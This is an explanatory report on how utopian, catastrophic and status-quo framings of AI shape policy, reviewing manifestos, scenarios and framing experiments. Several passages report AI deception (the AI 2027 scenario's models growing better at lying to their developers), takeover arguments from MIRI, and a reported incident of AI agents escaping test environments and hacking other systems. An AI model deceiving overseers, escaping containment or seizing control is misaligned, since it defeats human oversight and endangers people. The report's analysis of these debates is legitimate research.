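# Utopian, catastrophic and status-quo framings of AI and their influence on policy

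## What are the three framings, and how could a framing affect policy?

People who argue in public about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly describe its effects on society in one of three ways. In the utopian framing, AI is a route to great gains in health, wealth or freedom, and delay is the main danger. In the catastrophic framing, AI could cause mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Its proponents often speak of existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In the status-quo framing, AI is an ordinary technology, and existing institutions and laws can handle its gradual effects. Company heads, scientists, campaigners and economists have set out these views in manifestos, open letters and essays, and each view suggests a different kind of law.

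Legislators hear all three framings. It is hard to establish how much this affects policy, partly because people use the word "framing" loosely and partly because there are many steps between a message and a vote.

### What a frame contains

Communication scholars usually start from Robert Entman's definition in *Framing* (1993). Framing an issue means picking out certain parts of it and making them "more salient", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A text can use a frame to do up to four things: define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example is the cold-war frame in American foreign news. Reporters picked out civil wars abroad as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression, and endorsed US support for the other side.

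Applied to AI, the four parts come out roughly like this:

| | Utopian framing | Catastrophic framing | Status-quo framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Disease, poverty and scarcity last longer than they need to | AI could kill vast numbers of people or leave humanity permanently without control | AI brings familiar troubles, such as fraud, unreliable products and lost jobs |
| Cause | Caution and red tape slow the technology down | Developers race to build systems that nobody can reliably control, or that could help someone commit mass murder | Particular firms and users make bad choices, and some laws are out of date |
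| Moral judgement | Those who hold AI back share the blame for deaths it could have prevented | Nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's life | Ordinary duties of care apply, and exaggeration in either direction does harm |
| Remedy | Build and deploy faster, with few new rules | Binding limits on the most capable systems, up to a halt | Existing courts, regulators and laws, amended step by step |

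Few speakers use only one framing. In remarks that the Federal Reserve (2026) published in February, the speaker compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, which is the status-quo framing. The speaker also calls its likely long-run effects "profoundly positive" and warns that it may deeply disrupt labour markets in the short term. Mixing framings can also hide the policy options that a text leaves out. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by US state committees, found that the committees presented AI as revolutionary and unavoidable, with dangers that regulation could remedy. They hardly considered slowing the technology or refusing it. Entman thought such omissions were as important as anything a text includes, since few readers think of a missing remedy themselves.

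The best-known demonstration that wording matters is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When they described the outcomes as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain option, but 22 per cent chose it when they described it as 400 people dying.

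That result does not apply directly to AI, because the two versions of the disease question describe identical outcomes, while the three framings of AI differ on factual questions, such as how likely extinction is and how fast the economy will change. Someone who grows worried after reading about extinction may be reacting to emphasis or may have learned something. Entman cautioned that a frame found in a text does not necessarily influence its readers.

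### Naming the cause

An account of a problem that names its cause also assigns blame and suggests a remedy, including who must change. Political scientists, following Deborah Stone, call such an account a causal story. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a framework for studying AI policy, uses Stone's idea to check policy documents. Before anyone writes a remedy, the analyst asks whether the story identifies a responsible institution, a deliberate perpetrator, a party to regulate or the people affected. Diffuse AI harms may lack both an organised group of victims and an obvious culprit.

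Several terms for the causes of harm recur in the AI debate. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a hacker uses one to attack a power grid. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. Machine intent means describing a harm as the result of an AI system's own goals or choices, regardless of whether one thinks machines have minds. Structural risk is harm that arises from competition, incentives or institutions, with no single person or system at fault.

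The vocabulary is less settled than these sentences suggest. At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define misalignment as harm that the AI system "knowingly" causes against its developer's intent, and they list "The AI is an adversary" as the key driver. A footnote then stretches "knowingly" to cover a bias that a model picked up in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence for policymakers, puts loss of control under "malfunctions", beside ordinary unreliability. An adversary calls for guards and a malfunction calls for engineers, so the choice of word already leans towards a remedy. (Whether human misuse or machine intent explains AI harms better is a dispute of its own.)

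A causal story can also leave out deeper causes. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) discusses the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, and a regulator who heard only that explanation would have asked for better cameras. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

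### Frames, scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a course of future events, with or without a probability. Climate scientists use scenarios regularly, and *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the UN's climate panel (the IPCC), states that they are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A forecast estimates what will happen, usually with a probability. A frame is the way someone presents either one.

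A chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas includes all three framings. In June 2025 two of the bank's researchers, Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, plotted US output per head from 1870 to 2024 and drew four possible paths to 2050. One continues the historical growth rate of about 1.9 per cent a year. Another adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade. The other two depict a "singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes rapid and unpredictable. In the benign version, machines learn to produce everything, scarcity ends and output rises steeply. In the other, machines turn malevolent, humanity dies out and output falls to zero.

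Wynne and Derr gave neither extreme much weight, for lack of evidence. They called an extra 0.3 percentage points of annual growth "a more reasonable scenario", worth a few thousand dollars per person by 2050. Ten years of growth at 2.2 per cent instead of 1.9 would leave output about 3 per cent above trend. But 0.3 is the bottom of a range from economists at Goldman Sachs that runs up to 3.0, with a median of 1.5. At the median, output would be about 16 per cent above trend after ten years, so the article's calm tone is partly due to the choice of 0.3.

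Readers took the chart in different ways. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complained that no model, regression or even spreadsheet lay behind the two extreme lines. That would be a serious fault in a forecast, but it is a milder one in a sketch that the researchers labelled hypothetical. The columnist John Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, described the modest line, which was a scenario, as the researchers' "central forecast", a term they had not used. He also wrote of the bank itself considering the singularity, although the two researchers' article carries a notice that the views are their own. Richey used the extinction line to mock the hype, but a campaigner who wants AI halted could use it just as well.

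### From a message to a law

The simplest route from a framing to a law has five stages. Journalists, executives, scientists or campaigners put out a message that uses the framing. Members of the public become more worried or more hopeful. Legislators notice the change and spend time on AI. One of them introduces a bill, and then a majority votes for it. Showing that each stage led to the next requires a different kind of evidence.

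An experiment is the natural way to test whether a message affects public concern. Researchers randomly assign people to read different framings, compare their answers, and question them again some weeks later, because the initial reaction may fade. They would learn more by letting each person hear rival framings, as people do in ordinary life.

To tell whether public concern then moves legislators, researchers need long-term records of both to see which rises first. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, summarises a 2024 study of social media and Congress by the political scientist Daniel Schiff. In that study, public attention to AI rose before policymakers' attention only when people were discussing the economic side of AI, and discussion of its ethics had no such influence. Companies and scientists can also bypass the public and take a message straight to a legislator.

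In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, working with an AI think tank, emailed about 7,300 US state legislators, choosing at random which message each received. Legislators who received a story, such as one about a man wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, engaged about 30 per cent more than those who received only background on the think tank. Engaging meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. The random assignment makes this strong evidence that stories win legislators' attention, but the researchers did not measure any effect on bills.

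To link attention to legislation, a researcher has to compare what officials discuss with what they draft. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, made a similar comparison using 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020. Ethics appeared very often as a general aim but seldom as a specific policy. Schiff suggests that some of the ethical proposals had no workable technical form and that others, such as those on inequality, were unacceptable to American policymakers.

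Testing the last link requires voting records, amendment histories and testimony from the negotiators. Signé reports a distinction by the political scientist Nicole Herweg and colleagues between an "agenda window", in which a problem and a solution are joined in a proposal, and a "decision window", in which its backers try to get it adopted. Vetoes and the number of votes each party has matter a lot in the decision window, and neither has much to do with how well anyone described the problem.

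If a message had a 50% chance of surviving each of the four links, it would lead to a law only once in sixteen attempts, yet a study of any single link would still show success half the time. Nor does a law that follows a loud campaign prove that the campaign caused it, since the law may have been drafted years earlier.

### Streams, windows and focusing events

That drawer is central to the best-known theory of agenda-setting, the process by which some issues and not others receive the attention of the public and of lawmakers. Attention is scarce, so issues compete for it. (The distraction argument about AI, the claim that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from harms happening now, relies on this scarcity.) In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied the US federal government, rejected the idea that officials first find a problem, then look for solutions,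 then choose one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, set out the alternative. Three streams run side by side, largely independent of one another:

- In the problem stream, people compete to have a condition recognised as a problem that government should deal with.
- In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions over years and soften them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable.
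- In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the national mood make those in power more or less willing to act.

A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, an available solution and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. Most windows close unused. "Policy entrepreneurs", Kingdon's name for the advocates who bring these three streams together, keep a solution ready and wait for a suitable problem. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists. For AI, this means that a frightening or inspiring message works mainly in the problem stream. Advocates who use one still need a drafted remedy and a majority, and a rival with a less striking message but a finished bill may pass a law first.

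A policy window often opens after a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. Thomas Birkland, who made Kingdon's loose idea measurable, required that the event be rare as well as sudden, that it cause harm or reveal possible harm to a definable place or group, and that officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Even then, the effect is uncertain. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, with school shootings, which draw attention but seldom change policy. On highly contested issues, each side may respond to an event by filling the debate with its own version of the problem.

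Birkland's criteria fit the three framings of AI unequally. The utopian framing fits awkwardly because deaths that a delayed medicine would have prevented don't happen on any particular day. Officials learn about the gradual harms of the status-quo framing mostly through statistics. Advocates of the catastrophic framing fear an event that might leave nobody to legislate afterwards, so they have to rely on warnings and near misses, which can qualify because an event need only reveal a possible harm. Slower crises can also shape policy agendas. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 didn't meet the definition, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, but still profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the press.

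In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge the criticism that researchers who apply Kingdon's model share a vocabulary but not definitions. This weakness matters for any claim about AI framings, because a policy window is easy to identify once a law has passed. Anyone who claims that a framing opened a window should be able to say in advance how to recognise an open window, and should count the times the same message went out and no law followed.

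## What does each framing claim, and who puts it forward?

A framing has to be defined before anyone can count how often it is used. Each framing of AI has a few texts that supporters quote and opponents attack, and these are much more precise than the slogans people take from them. They contain premises to dispute, dates to check and usually a policy, though the policy is sometimes hard to find.

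The authors have different stakes in AI. The best-known utopian texts come from two men who run AI companies and one who invests in technology companies. The main catastrophic texts come from small research groups, and the main status-quo text comes from two Princeton computer scientists. A financial interest gives readers a reason to check an argument's premises, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

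### Abundance, and the cost of delay

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), is the plainest statement of the utopian framing. Andreessen thinks all other good things depend on economic growth, which can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He argues that only technology can keep growth going, because populations are shrinking and resources run out. In his view, free markets develop technology best, because prices carry information that no central planner could gather. He thinks AI matters most of all, as a "universal problem solver". He writes that slowing it down "will cost lives", and he calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

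Andreessen adds two arguments against the fear that the gains will go to a few. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its economic value, with the rest going to everyone else. He also relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. In his view this guarantees high employment at any level of technology. Neither argument fully supports his conclusion. Nordhaus's figure describes how people shared the benefits of past inventions and leaves out harm to bystanders. Comparative advantage implies that people will always have something to trade, but it doesn't guarantee how much they will earn from it.

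Andreessen proposes no legislation. His policy is mainly a list of things to stop, and his "enemies" include "tech ethics", "risk management", "trust and safety" and the Precautionary Principle, the idea that developers should show a new technology to be safe before they use it widely. He blames that principle for halting civilian nuclear power. His charge that slowing AI is a form of murder holds only if AI saves more people than it kills, and he says little to support that condition. He mentions "existential risk" as one name for a six-decade "demoralization campaign". Andreessen also denies being a utopian or having a political philosophy. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected both denials, and it is hard to disagree, since Andreessen looks forward to a population of 50 billion and names socialism as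 an enemy.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a more careful case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then asks how much extra intelligence would help when other factors limit progress. Experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are chaotic, and laws and habits change slowly.

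He works this out most fully for biology:

1. A few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR.
2. The same few researchers tend to make them, and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, and it took them another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor.
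3. So talent is the main bottleneck, and powerful AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.
4. Five to ten years at ten times the usual rate would bring 50 to 100 years of progress.

He therefore expects the end of most cancer and, more tentatively, lifespans of about 150 years. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments must follow others. The second step of his argument is the weak one. CRISPR looks as if it could have been discovered earlier partly because everyone now knows which oddity of bacteria was worth pursuing.

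Amodei is less sure about economics. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20 per cent a year, which he thinks would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 a head would rise to roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's level of about $13,000, and population growth would reduce both figures.

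Amodei sees no reason why AI should favour democracy by itself. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy", in which democracies secure their supply of chips, keep chips from rivals, build military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that join them. This requires export controls and close cooperation between companies and the state. Andreessen also wants democracies to be strong, but he expects markets to be the main way to achieve this, so a legislator persuaded by the utopian framing could support either approach.

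The third text, *The Gentle Singularity*, is a June 2025 essay by Sam Altman of OpenAI. It describes several self-reinforcing loops, in which AI speeds up AI research, income from AI pays for more data centres, and eventually robots build robots. Altman (2025) expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He admits that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but trusts people to adapt. He adds, much as a status-quo text might, that people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

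Altman proposes that developers first solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act reliably on what people collectively want over the long term. They should then make superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country holds too much of it. His good future therefore depends on solving a problem that writers who warn of catastrophe think nobody knows how to solve, and he gives little reason to expect a solution in time. Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Altman's essay in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, writing that the default is "for everything to be not fine".

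Amodei combines the two framings openly. He thinks most people underestimate both the benefits and the dangers. He usually talks about the dangers, he explains, because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas the dangers depend on what people do. Companies that praise AI can also "come off like propagandists". But he thinks fear alone won't motivate people, so he wrote an essay about hope. (He later wrote another, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, about slowing down.)

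### Extinction, unless governments step in

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their thesis in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which set out the same case more briefly in a 2025 text called *The Problem*. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, a comparison of AI manifestos, quote from it and summarise it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

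1. AI companies are deliberately building systems that pursue goals, because such systems are economically useful.
2. These systems will come to surpass human intelligence, and will then do science and improve themselves faster than people can follow.
3. Their goals will not match human well-being.
4. Control and resources help with almost any goal, and "keeping humans around is unlikely to be the most efficient solution" to whatever problem the AI has.
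5. Once such a system has taken power, people get no second attempt.

Amodei and Altman would accept the first premise and most of the second, since both describe how their companies hope to get there. Utopians and catastrophists disagree mostly about the third, which is whether developers can learn to choose an AI system's goals before it is too strong to correct. MIRI thinks the laboratories are not taking this problem seriously. It calls for an international agreement to halt or strictly limit the technology, and for a global "off switch" that would let governments stop its development. Its reason is that one company's caution would not prevent a less careful company from going ahead.

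*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story, with two endings, about an invented American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the company's best model, which makes both sides less willing to slow down. By March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a program that codes better than any human, but its research goes only about four times as fast because experiments still need computing power, a bottleneck much like the one Amodei describes.

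In AI 2027, the company OpenBrain can't tell what goals its AI systems have. It trains each model on written rules but can't check whether the model has adopted them. When training reduces the number of lies that staff catch, the model may have become more honest or better at lying. AI 2027 describes the model as trying to do what looks good to OpenBrain rather than what is good. The scenario has two endings, which start from nearly the same premises. In one, the race continues and humanity loses, while the other is more hopeful.

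The *AI 2027* team had worked at OpenAI and MIRI, among other places, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it readable. They presented the scenario as a forecast and "not a recommendation", and never claimed that events would follow its plot. Lifland told the podcast AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague statements are more likely to be true, but working out a future in detail gives people specific hypotheses to examine. The team considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later.

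The AI Futures Project published its policy proposal in July 2026 as a separate scenario, *AI 2040*, which it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), calls it a wish list and "a positive vision". So the team best known for a catastrophe scenario has also written something close to a utopia, reached through delay. By September 2026, staff at AI laboratories were issuing their own extinction warnings.

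### An ordinary technology that spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that utopians and doomsayers make the same mistake of treating AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

The argument depends on separating three stages. Invention produces new methods and abilities, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products, such as an AI code editor. In diffusion, people adopt the products and then slowly change how they work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan stresses the "big gap between models and products" and warns that a model's test results don't reveal whether a product is useful. Each stage has its own pace. If hospitals take many years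 to reorganise around a new tool, patients will wait many years for most of the benefit, however quickly laboratories make advances.

The essay's other main claim concerns control. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent, and they describe a future in which humans and advanced AI divide the work. This amounts to rejecting both MIRI's second premise and Amodei's starting point. They discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, but think these risks call for different remedies once people stop imagining AI as humanlike.

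They want policy to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them. They oppose drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence, which they think would make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal. According to an Aalborg University course page on AI governance, Denmark can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is normal, but may need new institutions if AI is exceptional.

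The essay's argument is not a case against regulation in general. A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that the argument does not extend to laws on harms that already exist, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, corrects misreadings of the earlier essay. Interest in the essay had surged after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointing. The guide describes this as strange, because the thesis is about how abilities spread through society, so the quality of a single model is little evidence for or against it. The guide also concedes that the view can sound "almost tautological", but defends stating it because so many people hold the opposite view.

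The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, doubts that gradual effects would show that AI continues past technologies and is therefore "normal", since the effects may be gradual only at first. The objection is fair, because a slow start is compatible with all three framings. Yet oliviahelens thinks the pair's policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason: AI is so unusual that Western countries can't risk slowing down their defences.

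### Critics of present harms

Oldenburg and Papyshev do not include Narayanan and Kapoor's view among the three narratives they compare. They divide the debate into existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars, who study how AI systems add to surveillance, exploitation and racial bias. They use one text for each group: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto and the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). They ask the same questions of each text, on four dimensions.

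| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Humanity survives, and only then can things get better | Growth and abundance without limit | Technology serves marginalised communities |
| Social order and values | Safety comes first; if AI is misaligned, everyone loses | Entrepreneurs and markets lead | Communities share in decisions and receive pay for their part in research |
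| Role of science and technology | Progress may slip out of human hands | Technology can solve every material problem | Technology is political, and some systems are better left unbuilt |
| Determinism or agency | Catastrophe, unless governments act together | Prosperity, if markets stay free | Lasting injustice, unless people organise against it |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three narratives are deterministic, in that each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its own solution. "Deterministic" seems too strong, because that "unless" leaves room for choice, and Andreessen closes by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is open. The comparison does show that each author recognises very few ways to change the outcome, and that these differ from author to author.

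The study has other limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. It is a snapshot, and one text cannot represent a whole movement. Amodei and Andreessen, for example, would give very different pictures of optimism. DAIR's document is mainly about how to conduct research, so finding a forecast in it takes some interpretation. The researchers also do not establish how such narratives reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. They also have their own position, recommending "pragmatic" governance through small trials, evidence from real incidents and redress for victims, which is closer to the status-quo framing than to any of their three groups.

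Critical scholars don't fit the status-quo framing, although like Narayanan and Kapoor they distrust predictions of superintelligence and want attention on what AI does now. The status-quo framing assumes that existing institutions can handle AI's effects, while DAIR's researchers see those institutions as part of the cause. They object that market demand and hype decide what gets built. They expect existing injustice to continue by default, and they want to change it.

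If an AI hiring system rejects too many black applicants, someone with a status-quo view would enforce discrimination law and make the employer test the software. A critical scholar may support both measures, but would also ask whether the employer should use such a system at all and whether applicants had any say in it.

### The framings in late 2026

Judging the status-quo framing against the evidence requires separating what AI can do from how fast its use spreads. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem by finding a way to compute the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network, in time proportional to the network's size and without relying on chance. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November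 2026). Anyone who took "normal" to mean that AI would stay mediocre was wrong. But an advance at the invention stage is no evidence of how fast hospitals or tax offices change.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI diffuses slowly, even though the software industry ought to adapt faster than most. The gap could still be a delay of a year or two. If releases and downloads catch up with coding by 2028, their argument will look much weaker.

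Some of the utopian predictions have also been fairly accurate. Altman wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that produce novel insights, and it did. In another essay he wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated about thirteenfold in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). It is too early to judge his prediction that 2027 might bring robots that do tasks in the real world.

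The larger promises are harder to check. Amodei counts from the arrival of powerful AI, so even if it arrived today, the century of biological progress he predicts would not be due until the 2030s. His argument implies an earlier test. If biology now yields about one CRISPR-sized discovery a year, it should yield about ten a year soon after powerful AI arrives. A new algorithm would not count as evidence of this, because developing one requires no cell cultures or clinical trials.

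Andreessen lists deaths from car crashes among those that AI could prevent. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). That month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. By Andreessen's reasoning, the ban will cause deaths. However, Waymo made the comparison itself, and an average over all roads doesn't measure how well the cars handle a closed freeway.

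The catastrophic framing has the most detailed record because *AI 2027* was written so that people could check it. The outcomes below come mostly from the AI Futures Project's reviews of its own work, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and a later update. The last figure is from Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

| What *AI 2027* depicted | What happened |
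|---|---|
| Mid-2025: AI solves 85 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 74.5 per cent |
| 2025: the leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months among the top US companies |
| Mid-2026: China starts to merge its AI research and concentrate its computing power | No sign of it |
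| Mid-2026: the best Chinese models are about six months behind | About seven months |
| End of 2026: the leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year | About $50 billion at OpenAI in late November |

Overall, the team judged that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later in 2026 raised this to between 70 and 90 per cent. Part of the rise may come from a change in method, because the team had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores on which reality had lagged. The team was also assessing its own predictions. Some outside support comes from forecasters at FutureSearch, who had found the scenario far-fetched in 2025 but wrote a year later that many of its predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

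Kokotajlo pushed back his forecast date for fully automated coding during 2025, then moved his median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, which is going 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Estimates of the speed-up for coding alone vary widely. In figures collected by the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold speed-up, while the evaluation organisation METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2 times and suspected that this was too low. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR later calculated that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. AI-assisted research would explain that, but so might a human discovery.

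A good score on revenue and coding is weak evidence about extinction, which depends on what AI systems do when nobody can correct them. There is some evidence on the smaller question of whether developers can contain them now. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. People recovered from those incidents, which fits Oldenburg and Papyshev's hope that society can learn from failures. MIRI's authors would answer that this stops working at the first failure nobody survives. No incident short of that can settle the disagreement, so they want governments to act before the evidence is complete.

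The *AI 2027* team's biggest error was about public concern over AI. They expected AI to climb steadily among people's concerns, but the survey they chose to measure this showed no rise. They now wonder whether they picked the wrong survey, since AI seems to them a much bigger topic than it was a year earlier.

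## Does reading about AI's promise or danger change people's views?

The *AI 2027* team looked for growing public concern in an opinion survey, which doesn't separate the effect of any one message from that of everything else in the news. Randomised experiments avoid this problem, and those on AI mostly agree that a single text can change the answers people give a few minutes later. They also suggest that it shifts opinions of AI itself much more than opinions about regulating it.

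### Hopeful and worrying articles

In May 2024, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen surveyed 3,165 Americans for a study in *Science Communication* (2025). Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some people then answered the questions straight away, while others first read a mock news article of about 400 words. The hopeful version said AI would make diagnoses more accurate, work more efficient and the public safer, and would tailor teaching to each pupil. The worrying version covered the same topics and warned, for instance, that students might no longer learn to write.

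People answered on scales from 1 to 7. Compared with those who read no article, readers of the worrying version were 0.67 points less supportive of developing AI further, and readers of the hopeful version were 0.24 points more supportive. The worrying article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the hopeful article did not lower it. Readers of the worrying article also trusted science less and agreed more strongly that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI applications.

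An earlier American experiment found much smaller effects. In 2021, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* compared a single sentence about social progress with one about a "Pandora's box" of dangers, including the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59 per cent among people who read the hopeful sentence, 55 per cent among those who read the frightening one and 58 per cent among those who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. Palm and colleagues think their effects were larger because their articles were longer and combined several themes. That is plausible, but combining the themes also makes it impossible to tell which of them produced the effects.

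Palm and colleagues also weakened their sample by removing anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, because the comparison group had no article to read. That group ended up with 1,330 people, against 829 and 877 in the other two, so it may have kept more impatient people. This could have distorted the size of the effects, but it would hardly explain why the two articles moved people's views in opposite directions.

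In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a similar test on a narrower subject with 2,142 Americans. Their hopeful text described how AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050, and by far more when combined with energy policy. Their worrying text warned that adding AI to every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses in a year. A comparison group read nothing. Each text attributed its information to a scientist for half its readers and to the news for the other half, but the source made almost no difference.

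The two experiments used different scales, so it helps to express each shift as a share of the whole scale:

| Opinion | After the hopeful text | After the worrying text |
|---|---|---|
| Support for developing AI (Palm and colleagues) | up 4% | down 11% |
| Importance of federal regulation (Palm and colleagues) | no clear change | up 3.5% |
| AI is good for the environment (Brodeur and colleagues) | up 10% | down 15% |
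| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies (Brodeur and colleagues) | down 2%, possibly by chance | up 3% |
| Subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling (Brodeur and colleagues) | up 8% | down 3%, a less certain result |

In both experiments, the worrying text changed opinions of AI several times as much as it changed support for regulation. This may be partly because people already wanted regulation. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the comparison group read nothing, and its support for stricter rules still averaged about 42 on a scale from −100 to 100. In their summary, the researchers list lower support for regulation among the effects of the hopeful text, but that result missed their own threshold for statistical significance.

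The hopeful text raised support for subsidies much more, probably because both the text and the subsidy were about energy in buildings. A message seems to affect policy opinions most when it more or less describes the policy.

### The "Doomsday" packet

The worrying texts in these two experiments mostly describe harms that Narayanan and Kapoor (*AI as Normal Technology*) would also take seriously. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used material closer to the catastrophic framing in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI, and asked them questions before and after reading.

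After reading the packet, participants had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results for confidence in safety testing were about 37 times as likely if the packet had an effect as if it had none, a ratio called a Bayes factor. For views of AI's effect on society, the Bayes factor was above 147,000, which leaves little doubt that opinions changed but does not measure by how much.

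Hou and colleagues also asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. The evidence favoured no change over a change in the blame placed on users, by about 5 to 1, and on developers, by about 3 to 1. The result for the AI system was inconclusive.

More surprisingly, reading several pages on catastrophic risk also did not clearly make people more inclined to agree with statements about loss of control, such as that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI. With only 97 readers, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

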